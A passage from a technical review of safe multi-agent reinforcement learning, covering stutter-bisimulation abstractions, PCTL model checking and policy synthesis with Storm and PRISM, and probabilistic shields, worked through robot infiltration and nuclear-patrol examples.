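A formula with a step limit can be true in one of two stutter bisimilar games and false in the other, because the games may need different numbers of steps for the same move. For example, P≤0.05(◇≤1 captured₁) limits the risk of capture within one step. It is true in h1 under every policy, because the robot cannot reach the doorway in one step, but false in H, where crossing carries a risk of 0.06. Since h1 and H are partners, no theorem about stutter bisimulation can cover this formula. Theorems about stutter bisimulation cannot cover the "next" operator either, for the same reason.

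A designer could make deadlines checkable again by adding a clock to the labels. But if the clock ticked at every step, the label would change each time and no two successive steps could be merged. A clock that ticks every hundred steps would be a compromise, though it would require one copy of the abstract game for each clock reading.

### Letting agents finish separately

El Mqirmi and colleagues relax the branching condition so that the shield doesn't have to synchronize the agents. Each agent's own labels form one set, and the labels for the whole team form another. Within each set, the labels must keep their starting values until they all switch to their final values. Different sets may switch at different times, so agent 1 can arrive in its room while agent 2 is still on its way.

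The relaxed condition applies only to the shield. The abstract game must still be stutter bisimilar in the strict sense. The shield must also check that an action leaves the overall probability of reaching the target groups unchanged.

The abstraction preserves fewer formulas. Suppose an unwatched passage joins HallA and HallB, and the joint option is for agents 1 and 2 to go from HallA to HallB. The agents arrive together in the abstract game, but agent 1 may arrive first in the original game. The following formulas show the effect of this difference, where hallB₁ means that agent 1 is in HallB.

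| Formula | Strict version | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|
| P<0.15(◇ captured₁) | preserved | preserved |
| P≥0.9(¬inB₁ U inA₁), with labels of one agent only | preserved | preserved |
| P≥1(¬hallB₁ U hallB₂), "agent 1 does not enter before agent 2" | preserved | lost |
| P≤0(◇(hallB₁ ∧ hallA₂)), "agent 1 is never ahead of agent 2" | preserved | claimed, but see below |
| P≤0.05(◇≤20 captured₁) | lost | lost |

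The theorem for the relaxed version covers three kinds of weak PCTL formula: those whose labels all belong to a single agent, those with a single label and any path operators, and those with any labels, provided that "eventually" is their only temporal operator (the theorem also admits the trivial path formula "Φ holds now").

The claim about "eventually" is too broad. The proof compares runs only at the points where joint options begin and end, but a formula that mixes the labels of two agents can become true in between. When agent 1 arrives first, the original run passes through a state where hallB₁ and hallA₂ both hold, but the corresponding abstract run has no such state. So for a team that follows this joint option, the fourth formula in the table is true in the abstract game and false in the original.

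This gap does not affect any of the flag-domain constraints that bound a probability, because each contains only one label. The designer does lose requirements about whether several agents move in a certain order or at the same time, which single-agent methods cannot express. For those requirements, the shield would have to enforce the strict condition.

### Partition refinement on six states

The algorithm that builds the abstract game starts with the largest groups the labels allow and splits them until they satisfy the definition. El Mqirmi and colleagues adapted it from a standard algorithm for systems without probabilities.

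We can add a state k to the example. It is also in HallA, but a fallen shelf separates it from h1, h2 and h3. From k, the robot can only cross in direct view of the camera, so it reaches r with probability 0.82 and c with probability 0.18.

1. **Initial partition.** States with the same labels go into one group: {h1, h2, h3, k}, {r}, {c}.
2. **Splitter.** The algorithm looks for a transition that some state in the same group cannot imitate with an option that respects the branching condition. "Cross" in h3 is one. The robot can imitate it from h1 and h2 by walking to h3 and crossing there, but from k it has no way to reach r with probability 0.94. Such a transition is called a splitter.
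3. **Refinement.** The algorithm divides the group into the states that can imitate the splitter and those that cannot. The partition is now {h1, h2, h3}, {k}, {r}, {c}.
4. **Stop.** The algorithm checks again. From h1, h2 and h3 the robot can imitate every move available in the others, by walking along the hall or waiting. A group with one state needs no check. No splitter remains, so the partition is stable, and its four groups become the abstract states.

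Each refinement adds at least one group, so the algorithm stops at the latest when every state is in its own group, at which point the abstract model has as many states as the original.

How much it shrinks the model depends on how freely agents can move within an area. If a gap in the shelf let the robot walk between k and h1 in both directions, it could imitate both crossings from all four states, so HallA would remain one abstract state with two options, "cross hidden" and "cross in direct view". If the robot could climb from h1 to k but not back, the algorithm would still separate k, because the robot could not reach the hidden crossing from there.

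### The safe and the optimal abstract game

El Mqirmi and colleagues use two abstract models of the flag domain that differ only in their probabilities. Their pessimistic model, which they call the safe game, assumes that agents always cross a watched doorway in direct view. Their optimistic model, the optimal game, assumes that agents always cross hidden. An exact abstraction would keep the three ways of crossing as separate options, but in these games an abstract policy chooses only the doorway, and the agents learn how to cross it. Since deep reinforcement learning may never find the hidden crossings, the safe game is meant to show how badly the agents can do, and the optimal game how well.

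Neither game is stutter bisimilar to the original. The safe game has no option that matches a hidden crossing with a risk of 0.06, and the optimal game has none that matches an open crossing with a risk of 0.18. The preservation theorem therefore does not apply to them directly, so the safety claim needs a further argument.

For one agent and a limit on capture, the argument is short. Let p be the risk of the next crossing and y the risk of capture afterwards. The total risk is

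x = p + (1 − p) · y

Since y is at most 1, x never falls when p rises. Replacing every p with its highest value therefore gives an upper bound on the true risk, and if that bound is within the limit, the true risk is too. For a single agent, this method is also safe for checking the nested requirement that agent 1 should nearly always keep a good chance of avoiding capture, because a higher detection probability makes both of the requirement's probability bounds harder to meet.

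With several agents, the argument can fail even for a simple limit, because a joint policy may let agent 2 react to what happens to agent 1. Suppose agent 1 crosses from HallA to RoomA, and agent 2 crosses from HallB to RoomC only if agent 1 gets through. In the safe game, agent 1 gets through with probability 0.82 and agent 2's crossing has a risk of 0.15, so the overall risk for agent 2 is 0.82 × 0.15 = 0.123. If agent 1 learns to hide and agent 2 does not, agent 1 gets through with probability 0.94, so agent 2 crosses more often and its overall risk rises to 0.94 × 0.15 = 0.141. A limit of 0.13 would therefore hold in the safe game but be broken in reality.

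The joint policy that El Mqirmi and colleagues selected seems to contain such dependences. In the optimal game, the agents reach the goal with probabilities 1, 0.8835 and 0.9422. If they acted independently, all three would reach it with probability 0.832, but the model checker computed 0.839. The difference is small, but agent 2's computed risk of 0.297 is only just below its limit of 0.3.

Formulas that mix good and bad directions cause trouble even for one agent. Suppose agent 1 travels from HallB through RoomC to RoomE and back, and the designer wants to limit how often it enters RoomE with a dangerous return trip ahead:

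P≤0.7(◇(inE₁ ∧ P≥0.3(◇ captured₁)))

| How agent 1 crosses | Probability of reaching RoomE | Risk on the way back | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in direct view (safe game) | 0.67 | 0.33 | true |
| Always hidden (optimal game) | 0.88 | 0.12 | true |
| Hidden on the way in, in direct view on the way out | 0.88 | 0.33 | false |

In the safe game, the cameras catch the agent so often on the way in that the outer limit doesn't matter. In the optimal game, the return trip is not dangerous. Both games satisfy the formula, but an agent that hides only on the way in violates it.

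For an upper limit on the probability of a single event, a sound alternative is to keep all three ways of crossing in the abstract game. For a fixed choice of doorways, the model checker can then compute the highest probability of the event over all of them. In the example with two agents, it would find the risk of 0.141 for agent 2. This takes more computation, but nobody has to guess in advance which detection probabilities are worst for the formula.

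A policy that meets a requirement in the optimal game may not meet it when the trained team runs. For the selected policy, agent 2 reaches the goal with probability 0.8835 in the optimal game, which satisfies the requirement of 0.8. In the safe game, a camera catches agent 2 with probability 0.297, so it reaches the goal with probability at most 0.703, which is below the requirement.

### Abstract models built by hand

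The York method does not use bisimulation. *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) models two robots that patrol six rooms of a nuclear power plant. The robots must visit each room at least three times without running out of battery, and strong radiation in one room can damage them.

The designer decides what to include in the model. Each room becomes a state, and each route between rooms becomes an action. Because the requirement depends on the number of visits, the model also records whether the robots have visited each room zero, one, two or at least three times. This gives up to 6² × 4⁶ (about 147,000) combinations of positions and counts. The model omits the robots' movements inside the rooms and the time they take. For the battery, it assumes the longest distance between two places, a worst-case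 choice like the one in the Imperial safe game.

In the PRISM code, each transition moves one robot, so the robots take turns. In the Imperial abstract game, the whole team moves at once.

The York model represents danger as a cost. Each visit to the irradiated room adds between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on which doors the robot uses and therefore how long it stays inside. The requirement limits the expected total to 0.20. This is conservative because, by the union bound, the probability of any damage is at most the expected total. Three visits at 0.07 total 0.21 and exceed the limit, although the probability of any damage would be 0.196 if the visits were independent.

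*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) automates the coding of the model. The designer fills in a matrix with a row and a column for each abstract state. Each cell records whether the move is possible, its reward and its cost. A program turns the matrix into a PRISM model for any number of agents. If the robots are of different types, the designer gives each robot its own costs. The same move can use less battery for a light robot but expose it to more radiation. The program saves work and prevents coding errors, but it does not check whether the matrix entries are right.

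According to both York publications, the guarantees hold for the model but may not hold for an environment it fails to capture. Riley notes that a policy verified on a wrong model may keep the agents from their goals or let them act recklessly, and proposes two fixes.

In partial policy reuse, an expert notices the error, corrects the model and verifies a new abstract policy. The agents keep what they learned about moves that the old and new policies share. Riley tested this in a search-and-rescue grid after opening two new passages and blocking others. The agents reliably collected all six flags after about 350 episodes, compared with about 1,000 when they started from scratch.

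With adaptive constraints, the agents look for differences between the model and their surroundings while they learn. If they find one, they switch to a safe backup constraint until a program has updated the model and verified a new policy. This works only if the agents can perceive the hazard. A blocked door is easy to notice, but a camera with a detection probability of 0.15 looks the same as one with the assumed 0.05.

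### What the automatic construction presupposes

Partition refinement replaces the designer's judgement with a computation, but it needs the transition function of the original game because it finds splitters by comparing the exact outcome probabilities of joint actions from different states. El Mqirmi and colleagues present their method for agents in an unknown environment, and people usually use reinforcement learning because they do not know these probabilities.

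Someone may know the transition function and still want the agents to learn. A simulator can contain the full transition function of a game that is too large to solve, and the agents then use learning to find a good policy. In that case, the function is unknown only to the agents. However, a direct implementation of the algorithm still has to go through the 820 million states that the abstraction is meant to avoid. El Mqirmi and colleagues leave a more efficient implementation to future work.

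Stutter bisimulation requires equal probabilities, but two estimates of the same risk from data will almost always differ slightly. If applied literally, the algorithm would put such states into different groups and could produce an abstract game as large as the original.

For the flag domain, El Mqirmi and colleagues require much less information, only the layout of the rooms and each camera's lowest and highest detection probabilities. That can be enough to group the states correctly, whatever the exact probabilities, if the risk depends only on the doorway and how it is crossed. But if the cameras also detect more in daylight and the labels do not record the time of day, states with the same labels have different risks. The designer cannot learn this from the layout or the labels, so has to know it beforehand or discover it from data.

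## Finding a joint policy that satisfies the formulas

Even in a small abstract game, the team has many possible joint policies, and only some of them meet the constraints. A model checker can test any given joint policy with routine arithmetic. Finding one that meets the constraints is harder, and for some kinds of formula no algorithm can always do it.

### Checking one policy by hand

Suppose agent 2 goes from HallB into RoomB, comes back and walks to the goal, crossing the watched doorway in direct view both times. Under this policy, the agent's part of the game becomes a Markov chain with five states:

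```
b0 --0.85--> b1 --0.85--> b2 --1--> g
b0 --0.15--> c
b1 --0.15--> c

b0: in HallB before the trip    b1: in RoomB    b2: back in HallB
g:  at the goal                 c:  captured
```

The model checker decides whether P<0.3(◇ captured₂) is true in b0 as follows:

1. It evaluates the innermost part of the formula, the label captured₂, which holds only in c.
2. It searches backwards from c along the transitions. The search reaches b1 and b0 but not b2 or g, so the probability of capture from b2 and g is 0.
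3. It looks for states from which capture is certain. Here c is the only one, so its probability is 1.
4. It solves a linear equation for each remaining state: x(b1) = 0.15 · 1 + 0.85 · 0 = 0.15, and x(b0) = 0.15 · 1 + 0.85 · x(b1) = 0.2775.
5. It compares the result with the threshold. Since 0.2775 is below 0.3, the formula is true in b0.

The searches for probabilities 0 and 1 depend only on which transitions are possible, so rounding errors cannot affect them. They also ensure that the equations have a unique solution. For example, if an agent stays at the goal forever, its equation is x(g) = x(g), which every number satisfies. The backward search sets x(g) to 0.

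When a chain contains loops, the model checker has to solve the equations together. Suppose agent 2 tosses a fair coin in b2 and returns to b0 on heads. Then x(b0) = 0.2775 + 0.7225 · 0.5 · x(b0), so its risk is 0.434 and the formula is false.

Nested formulas need one such computation for each probability operator. For P≥0.9(□ P≥0.6(□ ¬captured₂)) on the chain without the coin, the model checker first computes the probability of never being captured, which is 0.7225 in b0, 0.85 in b1, 1 in b2 and g, and 0 in c. Every state except c meets the inner bound of 0.6, so the model checker gives these states a new label. The probability of always staying in labelled states is 0.7225 from b0, which is below 0.9, so the whole formula is false.

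Reward bounds lead to similar equations that also add the reward for each step. If RoomB holds one flag, agent 2 can get an expected reward of 0.85 for the flag and 0.7225 for the goal, or 1.5725 in total.

The same method gives the risk of each return trip in the flag domain:

| Return trip | Hidden | In partial view | In direct view |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallB–RoomB or HallB–RoomC | 0.0975 | 0.19 | 0.2775 |
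| HallA–RoomA | 0.1164 | 0.2256 | 0.3276 |
| HallB–RoomC–RoomE | 0.2194 | 0.4009 | 0.5491 |

The safe game assumes direct view. Agents 2 and 3, whose limit is 0.3, can therefore make a return trip to RoomB (1 − 0.85² = 0.2775) but not to RoomA (1 − 0.82² = 0.3276). Agent 1 cannot make a single crossing from HallB to RoomB, because the crossing has a detection probability of 0.15 and agent 1's must stay below 0.15. A policy could still send agent 1 through a watched doorway in some runs, such as only those in which a camera has already caught agent 2.

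### The search over 1,000 policies

El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint policies for the abstract game and used Storm to check them. Only one met all the constraints. Storm computed these probabilities for it:

| | Captured, on the safe game | Reaches the goal, on the optimal game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.297 | 0.8835 |
| Agent 3 | 0.176 | 0.9422 |
| All three | 0 | 0.8393 |

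The expected reward on the optimal game is 7.80. Reaching the goal accounts for 2.83 of this, so the team collects about five of the six flags on average.

The two columns describe different games, so their figures cannot be added. Agent 2 has a 0.8835 chance of reaching the goal in the optimal game and a 0.297 risk of capture in the other. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities could not total 1.18 in a single game. In the optimal game, agent 2's risk of capture is at most 1 − 0.8835 = 0.1165.

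Agent 2's risk is only 0.003 below its limit of 0.3. If that risk came from two equally dangerous crossings, each would have a detection probability of 0.1615, and a rise to 0.1634 would break the limit. An error of about 1% in the camera probabilities could therefore reverse the result. Measuring a detection probability with a standard error that small would require recording about 40,000 crossings. The safe game provides a margin if the agents learn to hide, but the policy's safety then depends on what they learn.

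The figures are hard to reconcile. On the optimal game, agent 2's chance of reaching the goal equals 0.95 × 0.93, the chance of getting through one hidden crossing with a risk of 0.05 and another with a risk of 0.07. Making the same two crossings in direct view would carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.85 × 0.79 = 0.3285, which is over the limit. No fixed sequence of direct crossings gives exactly 0.297, which is further evidence that agent 2's route depends on what happens to its teammates. Readers cannot check this because El Mqirmi and colleagues do not print the policy.

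Storm computes probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from samples, so a policy that violates the formulas cannot pass by luck, however many policies are tried. But whether the search finds a passing policy depends on which policies it happens to try. If the 1,000 policies were a random sample and one in 1,000 of all policies passes, another batch of the same size would contain no passing policy with probability 0.37. With only one success, the true share of passing policies could plausibly be between one in 40,000 and one in 180.

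The method is meant to build a Pareto set of safe policies from which the designer picks one, but in this experiment the set contained only one policy.

### Letting the model checker find the policy

A model checker can also search for a policy itself, which is known as synthesis. For a single bound, it replaces each equation with a minimum over the joint options:

x(s) = minₒ Σ P̄(s, o, s′) · x(s′)

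The sum is over the successors s′. The solution gives the lowest possible risk from every state, and the minimizing options form a policy that achieves it.

Minimizing each agent's risk separately does not solve the problem for a team. If one agent has to fetch the flag in RoomC, the lowest risk for agents 2 and 3 is 0 each, because the other can go, but no joint policy gives both a risk of 0.

A linear program can handle several bounds together. Its variables y(s, o) are the expected number of times that the team chooses joint option o in state s. For every state s in which the episode has not ended, the expected number of choices must equal the expected number of arrivals:

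Σₒ y(s, o) = start(s) + Σₛ′ Σₒ y(s′, o) · P̄(s′, o, s)

Here start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 otherwise. The probability that a camera catches agent 2 is the sum of y(s, o) · P̄(s, o, s′) over all transitions in which captured₂ becomes true. This sum is linear in y, so each bound adds one linear constraint. The policy then chooses o in s with probability y(s, o) / Σₒ′ y(s, o′). Ohlmann and colleagues list both avoidance and reachability bounds as solvable in polynomial time by this method.

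The resulting policy may be randomized. If agent 2 makes the direct-view trip to RoomA with probability 0.9, its overall risk is 0.9 × 0.3276 = 0.295, which meets the limit of 0.3. El Mqirmi and colleagues use deterministic policies, so their search cannot find this solution. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. It keeps the long-run share of episodes with a capture below 0.3, but the risk is still 0.3276 in every episode in which agent 2 sets out for RoomA.

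The flag constraints would fit a linear program if they all referred to the same game, but the safety constraints refer to the safe game and the optimality constraints to the optimal game. A linear program over both games would find a policy for each, and no linear constraint can force the two to be the same. Using the safe game for both sets of constraints would be too strict, because its cameras catch at least one agent with probability 0.2775 or more if the team always makes two crossings, and O₁ allows at most 0.2. A designer could instead find policies that are safe on the safe game and then check their performance on the optimal game. This would never accept an unsafe policy, but it could miss a good one.

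### What happens as agents are added

The linear program is polynomial in the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has eleven situations and four options, and the team shares six flags, the numbers are:

| Agents | Abstract states | Joint options per state | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 704 | 4 | 2,816 |
| 2 | 7,744 | 16 | 123,904 |
| 3 | 85,184 | 64 | 5.5 million |
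| 4 | 937,024 | 256 | 240 million |

Synthesis is therefore easy for two agents, hard for three, and infeasible on most computers for four, unless the abstraction is made coarser or the game is split into separate parts.

Generating policies and checking them takes less memory, because the model checker has to store only the states that one policy can reach. A deterministic policy in the flag domain branches only when an agent passes a camera, so its Markov chain can be small even if the game is huge. However, passing policies become rarer as agents are added. If each agent's part of a random policy were acceptable with probability 0.1, independently of the others, one policy in 1,000 would pass for three agents and one in 10,000 for four. Real constraints link the agents, so the decline could be faster or slower.

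The York model grows more slowly because the robots take turns. With four options each, three robots have 12 possible moves in a state instead of 64 joint options. For six rooms with visit counts from zero to three, adding a third robot raises the upper limit on the number of states from about 147,000 to about 885,000. Each additional room multiplies the number of visit-count combinations by four, so large buildings are a bigger problem for this method than large teams. Because the robots take turns, the model cannot represent dangers that arise when two robots act at the same time.

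### Pareto selection and the York results

Safety usually conflicts with other goals, so there may be no single best policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose patrol schedule A has a total risk of 0.09 and uses 40 units of battery, B has a risk of 0.12 and uses 36 units, and C has a risk of 0.12 and uses 41 units. C is not Pareto-optimal because it is worse than A on both objectives. The choice between A and B depends on whether saving 4 units of battery is worth an extra risk of 0.03.

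Riley uses PRISM to compute such a set. The query for one of the maps asks for the lowest battery use and the lowest risk over 200 steps:

```
R"battery"min=? [C<=200], R"risk"min=? [C<=200]
```

A domain expert then picks a policy whose risk is within the limit. If the lowest-risk policy in the set exceeds the limit, no policy of that model can satisfy it, which generating policies at random could not prove.

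The query does not require the robots to finish the patrol. In the PRISM code that Riley prints, every move reduces the number of visits still due by one, so the robots cannot save battery by circling. If a designer added an option to wait, doing nothing would use the least battery, and the query would need to explicitly require the robots to finish.

Every move in this code also succeeds with probability 1, because the model represents danger as a cost rather than a random event. A deterministic policy is therefore a fixed list of moves, which a short program extracts by following the policy from the initial state. Under such a policy, the probability of finishing is either 0 or 1, so the 0.8 threshold that Riley and colleagues set in 2021 has the same effect as requiring certain success.

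In that first experiment, PRISM's policy gave each robot two rooms of its own and two rooms to share. The robots then trained for 200 episodes, using only the moves the policy allowed, and stayed within the risk limit throughout. Without the constraint, they needed more than 150 episodes to complete the patrol consistently, and their final policy had the lowest possible risk, 0.09, but broke the battery limit.

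Riley's thesis covers four larger tests, each with five training runs. An episode's risk is the sum of the risks of all its dangerous moves.

| Domain | Agents | Risk limit | Result with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, 8 patrol points | 2 | 0.10 | Risk steady at about 0.07 |
| Map B, 6 patrol points | 2 | 0.20 | Final risk between 0.10 and 0.15 |
| Map C, 11 patrol points | 3 | 0.20 | Risk mostly between 0.08 and 0.15, later about 0.11 |
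| Infiltration, 9 rooms | 3 | 0.30 | Agents learned to collect the seven flags in the verified policy |

On Map A, the same agents without a constraint repeatedly broke the limit, even late in training and despite a penalty for radiation damage. On Map C, two robots were light and used little battery, while the third was heavy but better shielded. PRISM's policy sent the light robots on the long journeys and the shielded one to almost all the irradiated points, although nobody had specified this division of labour.

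Riley tried three learning algorithms on Map B. Independent Q-learning ended with an average risk of 0.15 and 64% of the battery left. Team-Q, in which the agents learn the value of joint actions, ended with a risk of 0.10 and 51% of the battery. WoLF-PHC, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, ended with a risk of 0.11 and 68% of the battery. The differences in risk show that the constraint did not fully determine the agents' behaviour. To guarantee that the risk stays within the limit, the designer would have to check every pattern of moves the constraint allows, because the risk calculated for PRISM's schedule applies to only one of them.

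These tests support the claim that a verified policy can guide quite different learning algorithms. They are weaker evidence about whether the method scales, since all are navigation tasks with at most three agents.

### The limits of synthesis for full PCTL

Synthesis becomes much harder when probability bounds are nested. The policy's choices in one state can then determine whether the inner bound holds in another, so a solver cannot first find the states that satisfy the inner bound and then optimize the outer probability. The difficulty also depends on which policies are allowed.

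Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*, study formulas with step limits that must hold throughout every run, such as "the probability of reaching a good state within 5 steps is always at least 0.95". Their logic also allows comparisons between probabilities. Together with the results that Ohlmann and colleagues collect, their work gives this picture for a single decision-maker, which includes a team under central control:

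| Formulas | Policies | Finding a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Several avoidance bounds, or several reachability bounds | Any | Polynomial time |
| Full PCTL | Memoryless and deterministic | NP-complete |
| Full PCTL | Memoryless and randomized | Decidable, in exponential time |
| Step-limited bounds throughout every run | Deterministic, with memory | Decidable, in doubly exponential time |
| Step-limited bounds throughout every run | Randomized, with memory | Undecidable |
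| Full PCTL | Randomized, with memory | Sources disagree |

NP-complete means a proposed policy is quick to check, but all known algorithms for finding one can take exponential time. The Imperial method's generate-and-check search fits this description. Undecidable means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Bordais and colleagues prove undecidability using a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters. A randomized policy with memory can choose its probabilities freely after every history, and formulas can force these probabilities to encode the counters' values. An algorithm that could always decide whether a suitable policy exists could therefore also decide whether the machine ever halts, which is impossible.

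Bordais and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe synthesis with memory as undecidable for full PCTL. Ohlmann and colleagues also describe it this way in their introduction, but they list the problem as unknown in their table because the earlier proofs use step limits and do not carry over directly to PCTL without step limits.

*The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether some Markov chain satisfies a given PCTL formula. Bordais and colleagues note that this problem can be reduced to synthesis. In outline, the reduction uses a decision process in which the policy can choose the labels of the next state and their probabilities, so a policy satisfying the formula exists exactly when some Markov chain satisfies it. If the reduction covers all the operators in the 2024 proof, synthesis for the same formulas is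 also undecidable.

Researchers therefore restrict either the policies or the formulas. Considering only memoryless policies makes the problem decidable but may exclude solutions. For example, a deterministic memoryless policy would send an agent in HallB to the same room every time. An agent that must visit both RoomB and RoomC therefore has to remember where it has been, unless the labels record this. Restricting the formulas, as CPCTL does, keeps all policies available but limits what a designer can require. The flag-domain constraints contain no nested bounds, so the size of the game is a more serious obstacle there than undecidability.

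### When no policy passes

If a random search finds nothing, the designer should first check whether a solution exists. The model checker can compute the lowest possible risk for each safety constraint considered alone. If that risk exceeds the constraint's limit, the constraint is infeasible in the model. If every constraint is feasible alone, a linear program can show whether they can all be satisfied together in the same game.

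The abstraction may be too pessimistic. If the abstract game kept the three ways of crossing as separate options, agent 2 could return to RoomA either hidden or in partial view. But this helps only if something makes the agent cross in the chosen way. A shield would have to recognize and block direct crossings.

Relaxing a threshold is simpler, and Riley and colleagues suggest modifying the safety constraints when PRISM finds no policy. Raising agent 2's limit from 0.3 to 0.33 would allow the direct trip to RoomA, but it would also allow up to three more captures in every hundred episodes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a capture is. The designer should decide this before seeing which limit makes the search succeed, because a limit chosen afterwards would only describe the policy that happened to be available.

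Some tasks remain infeasible in any abstraction, however long the search runs. Agent 1 cannot always fetch a flag from RoomE, because the return trip exceeds its limit even if it hides at every crossing. The designer has to give the job to agent 2 or 3, open a safer route, or leave the flag uncollected.

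## Holding agents to the constraint during training

A model checker can approve a joint policy of the abstract game, but the agents act in the original game, and at the start of training they act at random. A shield has to keep them within the approved policy, or at least within the risk limits. To do so, it needs the probability of every safety-relevant event, such as each camera's detection rate. The shields discussed here have this information, even if the agents do not.

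### The Imperial shield step by step

Suppose the approved policy sends agent 2 from HallB to RoomC. Agent 2 does not know this and has to find out by trial and error. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. It looks up the abstract state that corresponds to the current state of the original game.
2. It reads off the joint option that the approved policy prescribes there. Agent 2's part is "go from HallB to RoomC".
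3. It works out where the action that agent 2 proposes can lead. A step within HallB fits the option, and so does a step through the doorway to RoomC, even though the camera may detect the agent there. A step into RoomB does not fit.
4. If the action fits, the shield passes it on to the environment. Otherwise it blocks the action, and agent 2 stays where it is and receives a reward of −1.
5. When agent 2 reaches RoomC, it has completed its option and receives a reward of 1. It waits until its teammates have completed theirs, and then the policy prescribes the next joint option.

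Step 3 uses the relaxed branching condition, so the agents don't have to pass their doorways at the same moment. El Mqirmi and colleagues leave all actions in the agents' action sets so that the method works with deep reinforcement learning.

Blocking an action is safe only if standing still is safe. Standing still is safe in the flag domain, where the cameras cover only the passages. A robot in the path of a moving vehicle would need a shield that substitutes an evasive action.

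Because the approved policy stays the same throughout training, agents cannot combine the risks of two policies by switching between them mid-episode. An update can change how an agent crosses a doorway, but not which doorways it crosses. The safe game covers the different ways of crossing, except where one agent's route depends on what happens to another. However, fixing the policy also prevents the agents from discovering a better sequence of rooms.

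As described, the shield checks that an action leaves the probability of reaching the target groups unchanged. Taken literally, this test would rule out hidden crossings in the safe game, because their detection probability is lower than the model assumes. The shielded agents in the experiments do learn to hide, so the shield there must use a looser test.

### Captures during training

To test the shield under random exploration, El Mqirmi and colleagues measured how often the cameras caught agents that chose every action at random:

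| Captured | With the shield | Without the shield | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0.4851 | 0.15 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1039 | 0.4601 | 0.3 |
| Agent 3 | 0.0743 | 0.5185 | 0.3 |
| All three in one episode | 0 | 0.1154 | 0.15 |

Agent 1's result follows from the approved policy, which never sends it through a watched doorway. The rates for agents 2 and 3 are well below the 0.297 and 0.176 that Storm computed on the safe game. Random agents do not always cross in direct view, and some may not finish their routes within an episode's 1,000 steps.

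Random agents are a reasonable approximation of the learning agents for much of the training, because the share of random actions falls slowly. It is multiplied by 0.99988 at each update. If updates happen once per episode, the share reaches its final value of 0.1 only after about 19,200 of the 20,000 episodes. But a half-trained agent could have a higher risk of capture than a random one, because it may have learned to reach the doorways before it has learned to hide. El Mqirmi and colleagues do not report captures for half-trained agents, so the claim that training is safe at that stage depends on the safe game.

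In another experiment, agents trained on the same abstract policy without the shield. An episode ended as soon as an agent did something the policy did not allow, and the agent received a reward of −1. This happened in 61% of the episodes over five runs. The figure includes any episode in which an agent left the policy, such as by entering RoomB instead of RoomC, even if no camera saw it. Being caught by a camera on the prescribed route does not count as leaving the policy.

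Even a shield that works perfectly allows many captures, because the three limits together permit an expected 15,000 over the 20,000 episodes, 6,000 of them for agent 2. At the rates measured for random agents, the cameras would catch agent 2 about 2,080 times and agent 3 about 1,490 times. Captures do no harm in a simulator, but this many would be unacceptable if each one meant losing a robot. A designer who could tolerate only ten captures of agent 2 during training would need a limit of 0.0005 per episode, a hundredth of the risk of the safest single crossing.

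### Why a limit on each action fails

The Imperial shield allows only one abstract policy. A more permissive shield could rule out actions based on their risk and let the agent choose among the rest. Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed such a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), and Heck, Macák and colleagues analyse it as the "δ-shield" in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

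The δ-shield relies on two quantities that a model checker can compute. V(s) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability if the agent takes action a first and then behaves as safely as possible:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The shield allows the action if δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), where δ is between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces it with one of the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, an allowed action has at most twice the lowest achievable risk. An additive variant limits the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) instead of the ratio.

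Neither version accounts for risks the agent has already taken. With a threshold of 0.05, the additive shield allows ten hidden crossings between HallB and RoomB, each with a risk of 0.05, although their total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The ratio version is also too strict in HallB. An agent there can always stay, so V is 0 and the shield blocks every watched crossing, whatever the value of δ.

Heck and colleagues give an example in which some risk is unavoidable. In a robot version of it, an agent has to leave a building through a doorway with a risk of 0.1, and can make two detours on the way that each add a further risk of 0.1. If the limit on total risk is 0.2, one detour is acceptable (1 − 0.9² = 0.19) but two are not (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Before each detour, V is 0.1 and Q is 0.19, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. The second detour stays within the limit only if the agent skipped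 the first, which the shield does not track.

The 2020 shield therefore gives a guarantee about each action but none about the whole run. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) note that the shield has no formal guarantee for the policy and may violate safety in practice. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield lets an agent make a series of choices that no safe policy could make.

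Heck and colleagues also found this problem in experiments. They tested the additive shield on four tasks, with three agents and three limits each, and the risk exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 cases. In a power-management task, where a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out, an agent trained only for reward had a risk of 0.479. The shield allowed all its actions, so the risk stayed the same under all three limits (0.01, 0.05 and 0.2).

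### No shield can allow every safe policy

If the limit is 0, a shield can make every policy safe without interfering with policies that are already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that doing both is impossible in general when the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a very small MDP. A fair coin sends the agent into a left or a right room, where it can choose a cautious action that never fails or a reckless action that always fails. Its risk of failure may be at most 0.5. An agent that is reckless in only one room, whichever room it is, has a risk of 0.5 and is safe, but an agent that is reckless in both has a risk of 1 and is unsafe.

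The limit applies to all possible runs together, but a shield observes only one run at a time. When the agent is in the left room and proposes the reckless action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only in the left room. If it allows the action, it must block the reckless action in the right room, which interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only there.

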